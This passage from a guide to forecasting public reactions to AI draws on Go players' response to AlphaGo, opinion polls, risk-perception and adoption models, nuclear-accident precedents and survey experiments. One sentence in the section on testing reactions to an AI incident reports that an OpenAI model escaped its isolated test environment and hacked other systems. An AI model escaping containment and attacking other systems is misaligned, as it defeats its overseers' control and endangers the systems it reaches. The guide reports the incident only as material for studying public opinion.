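Splitting the category would fix this, but each split leaves fewer past cases for estimating the reaction and requires a forecast of who the victims will be. With enough splits, the forecaster is back to predicting the agent's exact actions. A split is worth making when reactions to the two resulting categories differ a lot and both have precedents.

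### How Go players responded to AlphaGo

The board game Go has detailed records from before and after the arrival of an opaque agent. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lee and other experts had expected him to win all five.

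Hassabis (2026), the head of Google DeepMind, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unusual that commentators first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used". *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* explains that this was AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human would play the move, so the figure doesn't show how likely AlphaGo was to choose it.

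*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured how professional Go players changed as a group. It used more than 5.8 million moves, all from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the superhuman program KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one actually played. The quality score is 100% minus the difference between the two estimates. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 97%.

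The researchers scored each game's novelty as 60 minus the number of the first move that made its sequence different from every earlier game in the collection. A game that first differs at move 10 scores 50, and one that first differs at move 20 scores 40.

Quality was comparatively flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017. Novelty had been slowly falling, because a growing record of past play makes it harder to play something new, but it also jumped then.

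Familiar moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points and novel moves by about 1.1. Before the programs arrived, novel moves scored about 0.6 points worse than familiar ones, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the difference was less than 0.1 points.

Shin and colleagues found evidence that players did not improve only by memorising the programs' moves. Quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose for moves 21 to 50, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any earlier sequence of moves.

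A commenter on the LessWrong post *how go players disempower themselves to ai* argues that play after move 60 has not improved at all. The 2023 study cannot test this claim because its data stop at move 60.

### Which parts of the response were predictable

A forecaster in 2016 could have guessed that professional Go players would study the programs' moves and play better, without knowing what those moves would be. Choi and colleagues measured the improvement using 750,990 moves from games played between 2015 and 2019. Leela, the first strong program available to the public, was released in February 2017. Before then, the average professional move gave up 2.47 percentage points of winning chance compared with the program's best move. After the release, that gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30%, and younger players improved more than older ones.

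It would have been much harder to predict which moves players would adopt. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied standard corner patterns, defined as the first eight alternating moves in one corner of the board. The pattern that became the most popular after Leela's release had almost never appeared before it, and soon made up 18.7% of all patterns played. To predict that pattern, a forecaster would have needed to know which moves the programs tended to play, so the agent spread for the pattern's share was large.

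The four most common patterns made up between 8% and 13% of the total before the release and up to 37% after it. A forecaster could plausibly have expected this concentration without knowing which patterns would become more common, since everyone now had the same strong adviser. The fall in diversity is compatible with the rise in novelty, because players left the old sequences earlier but many moved to the same few new patterns.

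The apparent size of the response depends on how finely researchers measure it and how long they wait. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, mainly their first two moves. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change later returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. The main families of openings are still largely those established during the 20th century.

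*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) notes that many people expected the standard openings to disappear after Lee's defeat. They correctly predicted that players would experiment, but misjudged how far the changes would go and how long the disruption would last.

Some changes appear to have lasted. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) used professional games from 1980 to 2026 to measure how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another. Since AI arrived, professionals have sustained positions whose parts are more tightly linked, closer to those in games between programs.

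### Could chess have predicted it?

Chess players had met superhuman programs about a decade earlier, so they were the obvious precedent. Bobby Fischer became the youngest grandmaster (the highest title in chess) in 1958, at 15 years and 6 months, and his record stood until 1991. By 2002 the record had fallen to 12 years and 7 months, during a period when strong chess programs and the internet became widely available. A forecaster in 2016 could have used this clue to predict, correctly, that Go players would improve and that the young would gain most.

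Chess would have been a poor guide to the speed of improvement. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) studied the top 20 players overall, the top 20 juniors and the top 20 seniors in each year from 1985 to 2021. The top players overall improved gradually, in step with chess programs, while the juniors improved sharply around 1999. The neural-network programs of the late 2010s had no clear effect on the best players, although Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, said one of them had changed his style.

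Bilalić and colleagues suggest that Go players had more to learn than chess players did. Chess programs caught up with the best humans gradually, between about 2002 and 2006. In Go, the best program before AlphaGo was rated about 2000 when the best human was near 4000, and AlphaGo's successors soon passed 5000. The size of that leap was a coarse feature, and much of it was visible when AlphaGo won in 2016. A forecaster who adjusted the chess precedent for the size of the leap might have predicted a faster response, though this is easy to say in hindsight.

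Later evidence suggests that chess would also have been a good guide to the loss of diversity. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) compared the openings people played on an online chess platform just before and after changes to its AI feedback feature, using unrelated changes to the platform as a control. It found that AI feedback made the openings played across the platform less diverse.

### How far a board game carries over

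Go shows that a collective response can have a predictable direction even when the agent's moves are unpredictable. But Go professionals were unusually easy to forecast. They all wanted to win, and the programs estimated the chance of winning for every move, so the players had a shared reason to change how they played and a score to guide the change. Members of the public want different things from AI and have no such score.

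Go professionals also responded by studying the agent's choices directly, whereas most people learn about an AI system's actions from the news or from using a product. The records also contain only one history. Nobody can replay 2016 with a different move 37 to see whether the response would have been the same, so the agent spread in Go is estimated by reasoning rather than measured.

The case also shows that extrapolating from a steady past can fail. In early 2016, 66 years of nearly flat results would have given a forecaster good reason to predict no change in how well professionals played, but the quality of their play then rose sharply. The rise depended on strong programs reaching the players, and earlier records of human games could not have shown when that would happen.

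## Finding a starting estimate from polls and past reactions

A *starting estimate*, or base rate, is a forecast that uses only past frequencies or trends, before the forecaster considers the details of the case. For public reaction to AI, it can come from earlier polls on the same question or from how people reacted to other technologies. Polls show the current level of opinion and roughly how much it usually changes. They are little help with an event that has never happened, where a forecaster needs past cases and some idea of why people reacted as they did.

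### US polls since 2021

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has asked people six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the full series, shown here in percentages with the sample size of each survey.

| Dates | Adults surveyed | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
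|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 10,260 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 11,004 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 11,201 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 5,410 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 5,023 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Pew's next survey began two weeks later and found almost no change in concern. The 14-point jump came during the following eight months, as chatbots and news stories about them spread. Concern has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

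The 2021 survey used slightly different wording. It began with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". Pew had already dropped this wording by December 2022, so the change cannot explain the jump.

The simplest starting estimate for mid-2027 is the latest figure, 52%. A straight line through the first and last results would give about 55%, but 14 of the 15 points of growth came between two consecutive surveys, so there is no steady trend to extend.

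How far off 52% might be is harder to estimate. Since 2023, the no-change forecast has had a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 1.4 points. Over the whole series that error is 6.4 points, nearly all of it from the jump. The 1.4-point figure fits a year like the last three, while 6.4 points allows for another shock like the arrival of ChatGPT.

The flat total also hides changes among young adults and in expectations about jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 are now more concerned than excited, the first majority in that age group. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the share of adults who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71%, while overall concern changed by one point.

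Gallup, another polling company, has asked since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good. The share saying it does was 40% in 2023 and 31% in both 2024 and 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% now say AI does more harm, 52% say it does equal harm and good, and 9% say it does more good. The no-change forecast would have had a typical error of about 7 points on this question, five times its error on Pew's question over the same years.

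The Gallup series also shows that a reasonable explanation of a past trend can lead to a wrong forecast. In Bentley-Gallup's *Public Desire for Businesses to Speak Out Hits New Low* (2024), Stephanie Marken of Gallup linked the fall in perceived harm to people's growing familiarity with AI. A forecaster relying on this explanation would have predicted a further fall as familiarity grew. But between 2024 and 2026, perceived harm went back up even as the share of Americans who call themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70%.

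Several polls from autumn 2026 asked about other aspects of AI.

- **AP-NORC, 24–28 September, 2,140 adults.** Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% say AI is developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About a quarter think the pace is right.
- **ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October, 2,545 adults.** ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% call AI bad for society and 42% call it good.
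- **CBS News, September.** CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worry AI models will act on their own to harm people.

A single poll gives a forecaster a starting level but doesn't show how much that level changes over time. To predict next year's AP-NORC figure, a forecaster has to borrow a typical change from another series, which could be 1.4 or 7 points depending on the series chosen.

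### What wording changes

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys from 2026, all of which chose people at random instead of letting anyone sign up. The table gives their results in percentages, leaving out people who were unsure or gave no answer.

| Survey | Adults surveyed | Subject of the question | Negative | Middle | Positive |
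|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Pew, June | 3,488 | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52 | 37 | 9 |
| Gallup, May | 3,270 | Harm or good | 39 | 52 | 9 |
| Annenberg, June–July | 1,320 | Effect on the US over ten years | 39 | 35 | 18 |
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | Harm or good | 55 | none | 34 |
| Ipsos, October | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 57 | none | 42 |

More people are negative than positive in every survey, so a forecaster can be confident of that without knowing the wording. The size of the gap is harder to predict, because negative answers outnumber positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's survey but by less than three to two in the Ipsos survey.

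The positive share varies more (9% to 42%) than the negative share (39% to 57%). Many people with mixed feelings seem to lean positive when a question gives them no middle answer. The comparison is rough because the surveys were done in different months and asked about different things, but it suggests that "the share who like AI" is a poor quantity to forecast unless the question is fixed in advance.

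People also answer differently when asked about themselves instead of society. In the ABC News poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but 49% called it bad for them personally. A British participant in Gallup's question testing similarly reported being less worried about themselves than about jobs for people early in their careers.

*How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) describes those tests, which were interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Interviewers asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried, and many refused to choose. One woman in India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup replaced the question with separate yes-or-no questions about each feeling.

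Participants also generally took "AI" to mean chatbots. Most respondents were probably not thinking about other kinds of systems, such as one that runs a power grid, which matters for anyone using these polls to forecast reactions to such systems.

One survey differs sharply from the others. Just Capital (2026) found in April that 70% of the US public expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years, up from 58% the previous autumn. Even if the question offered no middle answer, that would explain only part of the difference, because only 42% chose "good" in the two-way Ipsos question. A forecaster who started from this survey would have been wrong about both the level and the direction of opinion on most other questions.

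Answers to specific questions can also change while answers to general ones stay about the same. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys, four months apart, of mostly the same people. Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's area rose from 49% to 61%. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, which could be sampling error. Someone who used the general question to forecast local opposition would have missed the 12-point rise.

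### How the US differs from other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers to a Pew Research Center question in 25 countries. In the median country, 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with about half in the US and 16% in South Korea.

*Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries in Gallup's 2026 survey. This more positive result may be partly due to the questions Gallup asked, because Pew found no country in which excitement was the most common answer.

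Changes in opinion may carry over between countries better than levels do. The polling company Ipsos asks people around the world whether products that use AI make them nervous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows the share who agree rising from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2025, close to the rise in Pew's US figures. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports a sudden change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and attributes it to ChatGPT. The set of countries surveyed has changed over the years, so the match is only approximate, but a single shock seems to have affected many countries at once.

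### Dread and unfamiliarity

A forecaster cannot predict from polls alone how people would react to a serious AI accident. Social scientists have proposed several models of collective reaction that might help. Four are especially relevant to AI, and they deal with different quantities: perceived risk, demand for policy, attention and use.

The psychologist Paul Slovic studied why people fear some technologies more than others. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he describes surveys in which people rated 81 hazards on 18 characteristics, such as whether the harm is delayed and whether people exposed can control it. Two broad factors accounted for most of the differences between hazards.

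- **Dread** is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and fatal, and when the people who bear the risk are not the ones who benefit.
- **Unfamiliarity**, which Slovic called "unknown risk", is high when a hazard is new, invisible, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science.

Dread was a better guide than expected deaths to how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Expected deaths mattered much less to the public than to experts. Members of the League of Women Voters (a US civic group) and a sample of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

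Slovic also argued that an accident can act as a signal. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people think they understand trains, but a small accident at a nuclear reactor may alarm a whole country because people take it as a warning about what could happen next.

AI appears to score high on both factors. In the ABC News poll, 33% saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction and 73% saw a high risk of it hacking secure computer systems. The model therefore predicts that people will see AI as highly risky, strongly support regulating it, and react strongly to even a small accident if they see the accident as a sign that AI is out of control.

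The evidence for the model comes mainly from comparing average ratings of different hazards. Slovic's critics found that the characteristics it uses explain much less of the differences between individuals, but this is a minor problem when forecasting an average. A more serious problem for forecasting is that comparing hazards at one time does not show how fast opinion about a single hazard will change.

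Familiarity also affects attitudes less simply than the model suggests. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54% of non-users. Yet Gallup found that perceived harm rose along with familiarity. One possible reason is that learning to use a chatbot does not teach people what more capable systems will do. Another possible reason is that people who already like AI are more likely to use it.

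### Demand for policy as a thermostat

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat. A thermostat calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops once the room warms up. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), he proposed that people call for more of a policy when the government supplies less than they want, and that the call weakens as the supply grows. As an equation:

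R = P* − P

P* is the amount of policy the public wants, P is the amount it has, and R is its demand for more. Suppose people want AI regulation with a strictness of 60 on some scale and current law provides 30, so R is 30. If a new law raises the strictness to 50, R falls to 10, even though nobody has changed their mind about how strict the rules should be.

Wlezien tested this with US surveys that asked whether the government spent too much, too little or the right amount on defence and on several social programmes. Support for more spending tended to fall after spending rose, most clearly for defence. In 1980, 56% of Americans told the General Social Survey that the country spent too little on defence. By 1982, with a large military build-up under way, about 30% did.

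For AI, the matching quantity is the share of people who say the government has done too little to regulate it. Annenberg found 65% in early 2026 and 68% in the summer, a difference within sampling error. The model predicts that this share will stay high while governments do little that people notice, and fall after a major law takes effect.

The forecast can fail if people do not notice the law. Stuart Soroka and Wlezien argue in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010) that the public responds less clearly when several levels of government share responsibility, as they do for AI in the US. The forecast can also fail if P* rises at the same time. If AI systems become more capable as fast as the rules become stricter, the gap remains and demand does not fall.

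### The cycle of attention

The economist Anthony Downs's essay *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) divides public attention to a problem into five stages. In the first, the problem exists but only specialists care about it. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, which becomes enthusiastic about solving the problem. In the third, people gradually realise what a solution would cost, and in the fourth, their interest declines. In the fifth, the problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals.

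Downs thought the cycle applied to problems that most people do not suffer from, that are caused by arrangements which also benefit many people, and that are not exciting enough to stay in the news for long. He also thought that agencies and programmes created during the enthusiastic stage usually outlast it, so public attention may continue to have effects after it disappears.

His evidence was examples from US politics, mainly concern about pollution, and he gave no figures for how long each stage lasts. The model can therefore help predict that attention will fall after a shock, but not when.

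Whether AI fits Downs's model depends on how many people it hurts directly. In Annenberg's early 2026 survey, 29% were worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, 41% were not, and most of the rest were not working. If only a minority lose work, the model predicts that alarm about AI and jobs will fade from the news even if the losses continue. But 44% of people aged 30 to 49 were worried. If many of them lost work, a condition for the cycle would no longer hold, and attention could stay high for years.

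### The adoption curve

Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, modelled how a new product spreads. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), he assumed that people adopt a product for two reasons: outside influences such as advertising and news, and the example of people who have already adopted it. Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far. The rate of adoption is

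dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

p is the strength of outside influence and q is the strength of imitation. The equation includes the factor 1 − F because only people who haven't adopted the product yet can adopt it. Growth is slow at first because there are few people to imitate. It speeds up as F rises, then slows as fewer potential customers remain.

Bass fitted the equation to past sales of 11 products, including refrigerators and televisions, and correctly forecast that US sales of colour televisions would peak in 1968. A later review of many such studies found average values of about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. With these values, the rate of adoption peaks after about six years, when 46% of eventual adopters have the product.

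To apply the equation to AI, a forecaster also has to estimate the ceiling, the share of the population that will ever adopt it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and 51% do not. The Next Web (2026) reports that 60% of these non-users gave lack of interest as their reason. The ceiling is about 69% of adults if everyone except this uninterested group adopts, and 100% if the group eventually adopts too.

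Suppose use rose from 33% to 49% in two years and p is 0.03. Then q has to be about 0.26 with a ceiling of 100%, or 0.44 with a ceiling of 69%. The two versions fit the past equally well and give these forecasts:

| Ceiling | 2028 | 2032 |
|--|--|--|
| 100% of adults | 64% | 86% |
| 69% of adults | 60% | 67% |

The choice of ceiling hardly affects the forecast two years ahead but changes it by 19 points six years ahead. Two data points are not enough to tell which ceiling is right. More surveys would help, especially once growth begins to slow.

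The equation also assumes that nobody stops using the product. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share using it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. The second survey took place in summer, when students may use AI less, so these changes may not be the start of a decline. Either way, Bass's model applies only to adoption, not to regular use.

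### When use and dislike rise together

Between 2024 and 2026, chatbot use in the US rose from a third of adults to about half, while the share who saw more harm than good in AI rose from 31% to 39%. Bass's model is consistent with both increases, because people can copy their colleagues without liking what they copy. The combination is more surprising given a 1994 study by Ali Alhakami and Slovic, which found that people who see large benefits in a technology tend to see small risks in it. Based on that finding, one would expect new users to become less worried.

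The Annenberg figures help to explain how AI use and hostility toward AI can rise together. In summer 2026, about 21% of adults did not use AI, and 54% of them expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 40% of light users. If every non-user became a light user and adopted light users' views, the national share expecting a negative effect would fall by 21% of 14 points, or about 3 points. That would not offset the 8-point rise that Gallup measured in a single year. So a forecaster should not treat rising adoption as a reason to expect much friendlier opinion, or hostile opinion as a reason to expect people to stop using AI.

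The other models can also seem to conflict. Suppose an AI accident raises both attention and demand for regulation, and no new law follows. Downs's model predicts that attention will fall within months or years anyway, while Wlezien's predicts that demand for regulation will stay high because nothing has satisfied it. Both could be right, since people may pay less attention to AI while most still tell pollsters that the government has done too little.

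If a law passes and demand falls, it is hard to tell whether the law satisfied people or they lost interest. A forecaster can learn more from places that had a similar shock but passed no law.

A law can close the gap in Wlezien's equation without making AI seem more controllable, so in Slovic's model, perceived risk may stay high after demand for regulation falls. Polls on demand for regulation therefore cannot replace polls on perceived risk, or vice versa.

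### Nuclear power after an accident

Nuclear power is the most natural past case to compare with a serious AI accident, because it ranked high on both dread and unfamiliarity and pollsters asked about it before and after three major accidents. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, and nobody died in the accident. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

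The table shows support among US adults.

| Accident | Question | Before | After |
|--|--|--|--|
| Three Mile Island | Build more nuclear plants (CBS News) | 69% (July 1977) | 46% (April 1979) |
| Fukushima | Build more nuclear plants (CBS News) | 57% (July 2008) | 43% (March 2011) |
| Fukushima | Promote more use of nuclear power (Pew) | 47% (October 2010) | 39% (March 2011) |
| Fukushima | Use nuclear energy as one source of electricity (Gallup) | 57% (early March 2011) | 57% (March 2012) |

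CBS News found that 34% favoured building more nuclear plants after Chernobyl, the lowest of these figures, but its earlier result for comparison was seven years old.

Support for expanding nuclear power fell each time, as Slovic's model would predict. The measured drop depends partly on the time between polls. Pew's surveys were five months apart and show a drop of 8 points. The CBS News surveys around Fukushima were nearly three years apart and show a drop of 14 points, some of which may have come before the accident. Some of the 23-point drop around Three Mile Island may also have come before that accident.

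Gallup's polls show no apparent reaction, possibly because much of the initial reaction had faded before the second poll. The first ended five days before the accident, and the next came a year later. Pew's figure had also recovered to 44% by March 2012. Gallup also asked a milder question, about using nuclear energy as one source among several rather than about expanding it.

Gallup's figure then fell to 44% in 2016, with no new accident. Gallup suggested that low petrol prices had made Americans less worried about energy supplies. By 2025 the figure had risen to 61%. Ordinary changes over several years therefore moved opinion more than a triple meltdown overseas had after one year.

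Use of nuclear power also rose along with dislike of it. It supplied about 11% of US electricity in 1980 and 19% in 1990, as companies finished plants they had begun earlier. Bass's model does not apply because the public had little choice, but hostile opinion did not prevent growth.

Government decisions were much harder to predict than opinion. Germany extended the working lives of its reactors in 2010, but within four months of the Fukushima accident its parliament voted to close all of them by 2022. France, which depended far more on nuclear power, kept its reactors. A forecaster who knew the exact details of the accident would still have needed to know a great deal about German politics to predict the vote.

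### Choosing between past cases

Self-driving cars offer a more direct comparison because they are AI systems. In March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The American Automobile Association, a motoring organisation, had found in late 2017 that 63% of US drivers would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. That figure rose to 73% in April 2018 and was 71% a year later. But it had fallen from 78% to 63% during 2017 without a comparable event, so the accident may not explain all of the later rise.

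A forecaster could average these cases to get a starting estimate of how an AI accident would affect opinion. Opinion shifted against the technology by 23 points after Three Mile Island, by an average of 11 in the two polls taken just after Fukushima, and by 10 after Tempe. The average across the three accidents is about 15 points. The true effect is probably smaller, because some of the polls were years apart.

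This average is more useful the more closely the past cases match the one being forecast. First, they should measure the same quantity. The nuclear polls measured opinions on policy and the car poll measured personal fear, so neither would be a good guide to how many people will cancel a chatbot subscription. The cases should also match in broad features, including how many people died, whether the victims had agreed to take the risk, and whether the same system was still operating elsewhere.

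When choosing a past case to estimate from, the reason people reacted matters more than how closely the technology resembles AI. People use a chatbot much as they use a search engine, but if they react to an AI accident because they fear losing control of AI, past reactions to nuclear power may be a better guide. If they react because a product they rely on has failed, reactions to a car recall may be more useful. A forecaster who cannot tell which reason will dominate should make an estimate from each case and give a range wide enough to cover both.

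People also remember cases more easily when the public reacted strongly, as it did to Three Mile Island. Few remember the industrial accidents that caused little alarm, so a forecaster who lists only famous cases will overestimate the typical reaction. A better approach is to start from a list compiled without regard to the reaction, such as all accidents above a certain number of deaths in a given period, and then look up the polls.

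The next reaction may be larger than any on the list, even if the list is good. If the new case is similar enough to the n past cases that all are equally likely to produce the largest reaction, the chance that the new one will do so is 1/(n+1). With three past accidents, that chance is one in four, so even under these favourable assumptions a forecaster should not treat 23 points as a maximum.

Those assumptions are weakest for an unprecedented event. Operators could shut down the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island, and Uber could stop its test cars. If an AI system caused a disaster and nobody could switch it off, or hospitals and banks depended on it too heavily for anyone to switch it off, people would be reacting to a continuing danger, which was not true in any of these cases. Adding more nuclear accidents to the list wouldn't make the estimate more relevant to that situation, though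 it would make it look more precise.

Pew's series gives a milder example. In December 2022 a forecaster would have had two results, 37% and 38%, and therefore only one past change, of one point. The 1/(n+1) rule would have given an even chance that the next change would be larger, but it would not have indicated how much larger, and the next change was 14 points.

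## Testing reactions in advance with experiments and simulated respondents

Past polls and accidents are a weak guide to an event that has no precedent. A forecaster can instead run a survey experiment, describing the event to people and measuring how they respond, or use *simulated respondents*, which are language models prompted to answer as particular people or groups would. Both methods give conditional forecasts, which estimate how people would react if an accident happened but not how likely the accident is.

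### How a survey experiment works

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide people into groups, give each group a different text to read, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike. If 70% of the people who read about an accident want a shutdown, compared with 60% of a control group that read nothing, the estimated effect of reading about it is 10 percentage points.

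The standard error of this difference is

√[p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. With 500 people in each group it is 3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 16 points.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Each person was shown one of three invented political statements about automation and AI, or none. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology, and the balanced one combined the two. The researchers then asked participants whether politicians should intervene, and why.

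In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | People who read it | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses |
|--|--|--|--|
| Pessimistic | 2,650 | +6.7 | +12.1 |
| Balanced | 2,691 | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Optimistic | 2,773 | −2.6 | −2.9 |

All three statements raised support for regulation, redistribution and education slightly and by similar amounts. A forecaster could have used the experiment to predict that gloomy news about jobs would increase demand for government action, but not which action people would want.

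Warning people that AI will soon threaten jobs seems to have little effect. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told randomly chosen groups of US adults that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the earlier dates generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for policies such as a universal basic income. Together, the three warnings raised concern but did not change policy preferences. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, possibly because it seemed the most credible.

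That experiment had 2,440 participants in four groups. If the groups were equal, the standard error of a difference between two of them would be up to 2.9 points on a yes-or-no question, so the experiment could have missed a real difference of three or four points between two dates.

### Testing reactions to an AI incident

Both experiments used predictions about jobs rather than reports of something an AI system had done. The nearest evidence on an actual incident comes from two rounds of focus groups that Engagious, a message-testing firm, ran in July and August 2026 and described in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In the first round, participants heard that the heads of AI companies had warned of catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

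In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment and hacked others. The firm reports a sizable persuasive effect, and many participants were horrified. But it did not randomly assign people to the two versions, and it also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not explain the whole difference.

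A randomised version could also test the premise that people respond mainly to coarse features. One group would read that the AI system running a parcel network laid off 1,000 drivers after choosing a particular set of routes. A second group would read about the same layoffs with very different routes, and a third about the first set of routes with 10,000 layoffs. If the premise is right, the first two groups should give nearly the same answers and the third should differ. Researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two groups.

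Researchers can vary several features at once with a *conjoint experiment*, in which they show people pairs of options whose features are set at random and ask which they prefer. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this design for AI regulation. Its proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. A forecaster could do the same with incidents, varying the number of deaths, who the victims were and whether the system was still running.

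### Why real reactions differ from stated ones

Battiston and colleagues also measured whether people acted on their answers. They offered participants three real petitions on Change.org, one matching each statement. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% of the sample did.

Part of this gap is due to inconvenience, because the link to the petition appeared only on the survey's last screen. The petitions' relative popularity also changed. In the control group, 17% chose the pessimistic petition and 16% the balanced one. Among people from the whole sample who actually signed, 36% chose the pessimistic petition and 52% the balanced one. So a forecaster who scaled down everyone's stated intentions by the same proportion would probably have picked the wrong petition as the most popular.

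The effects on opinion also faded. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences between the groups. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the US presidential election and the German government had fallen, so people had other news to think about.

Experiments also make sure that people notice the event. Participants in this one had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue. Outside the experiment, many people miss the news. For example, most participants in the Engagious groups had not heard of the Hugging Face incident before. If only 40% of the public encountered a pessimistic message, and they reacted as the experiment's participants did, the national effect would be 2.7 points instead of 6.7.

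Real reactions can also be larger than stated ones. A participant reads one text once, alone, whereas a serious accident would bring weeks of news coverage and arguments with friends. People may also discount a danger they know is hypothetical. Pew's measure of concern rose 14 points after ChatGPT's release, about twice the effect of the pessimistic statement. Forecasters should therefore expect stated intentions to exaggerate action, but they cannot assume that experiments exaggerate changes in opinion.

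### How to build simulated respondents

Simulations are much cheaper than surveys, and a forecaster can run hundreds of imagined events in a day. The usual procedure is as follows.

1. Choose the population, the question and the possible answers, as for an ordinary poll.
2. Describe the respondents to a language model. The description can cover the whole population or a single invented person, called a *persona*, with a given age, education, political party and so on. A *digital twin* is a persona based on the answers or interview of one real person.
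3. Ask the model for each persona's answer, or ask it directly what percentage of the population would choose each option.
4. If using personas, average their answers, weighting them so that the mix of ages, parties and other traits matches the population.
5. To estimate the reaction to an event, run the simulation with and without an account of the event in the prompt and subtract one result from the other.

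Argyle and colleagues (2023) popularised simulated respondents in *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, descriptions of real participants in US election surveys, and called the results "silicon samples". *Mind the Gaps* (2026) points out that their evaluation compared the distribution of answers across groups and did not check whether the model matched individuals' answers.

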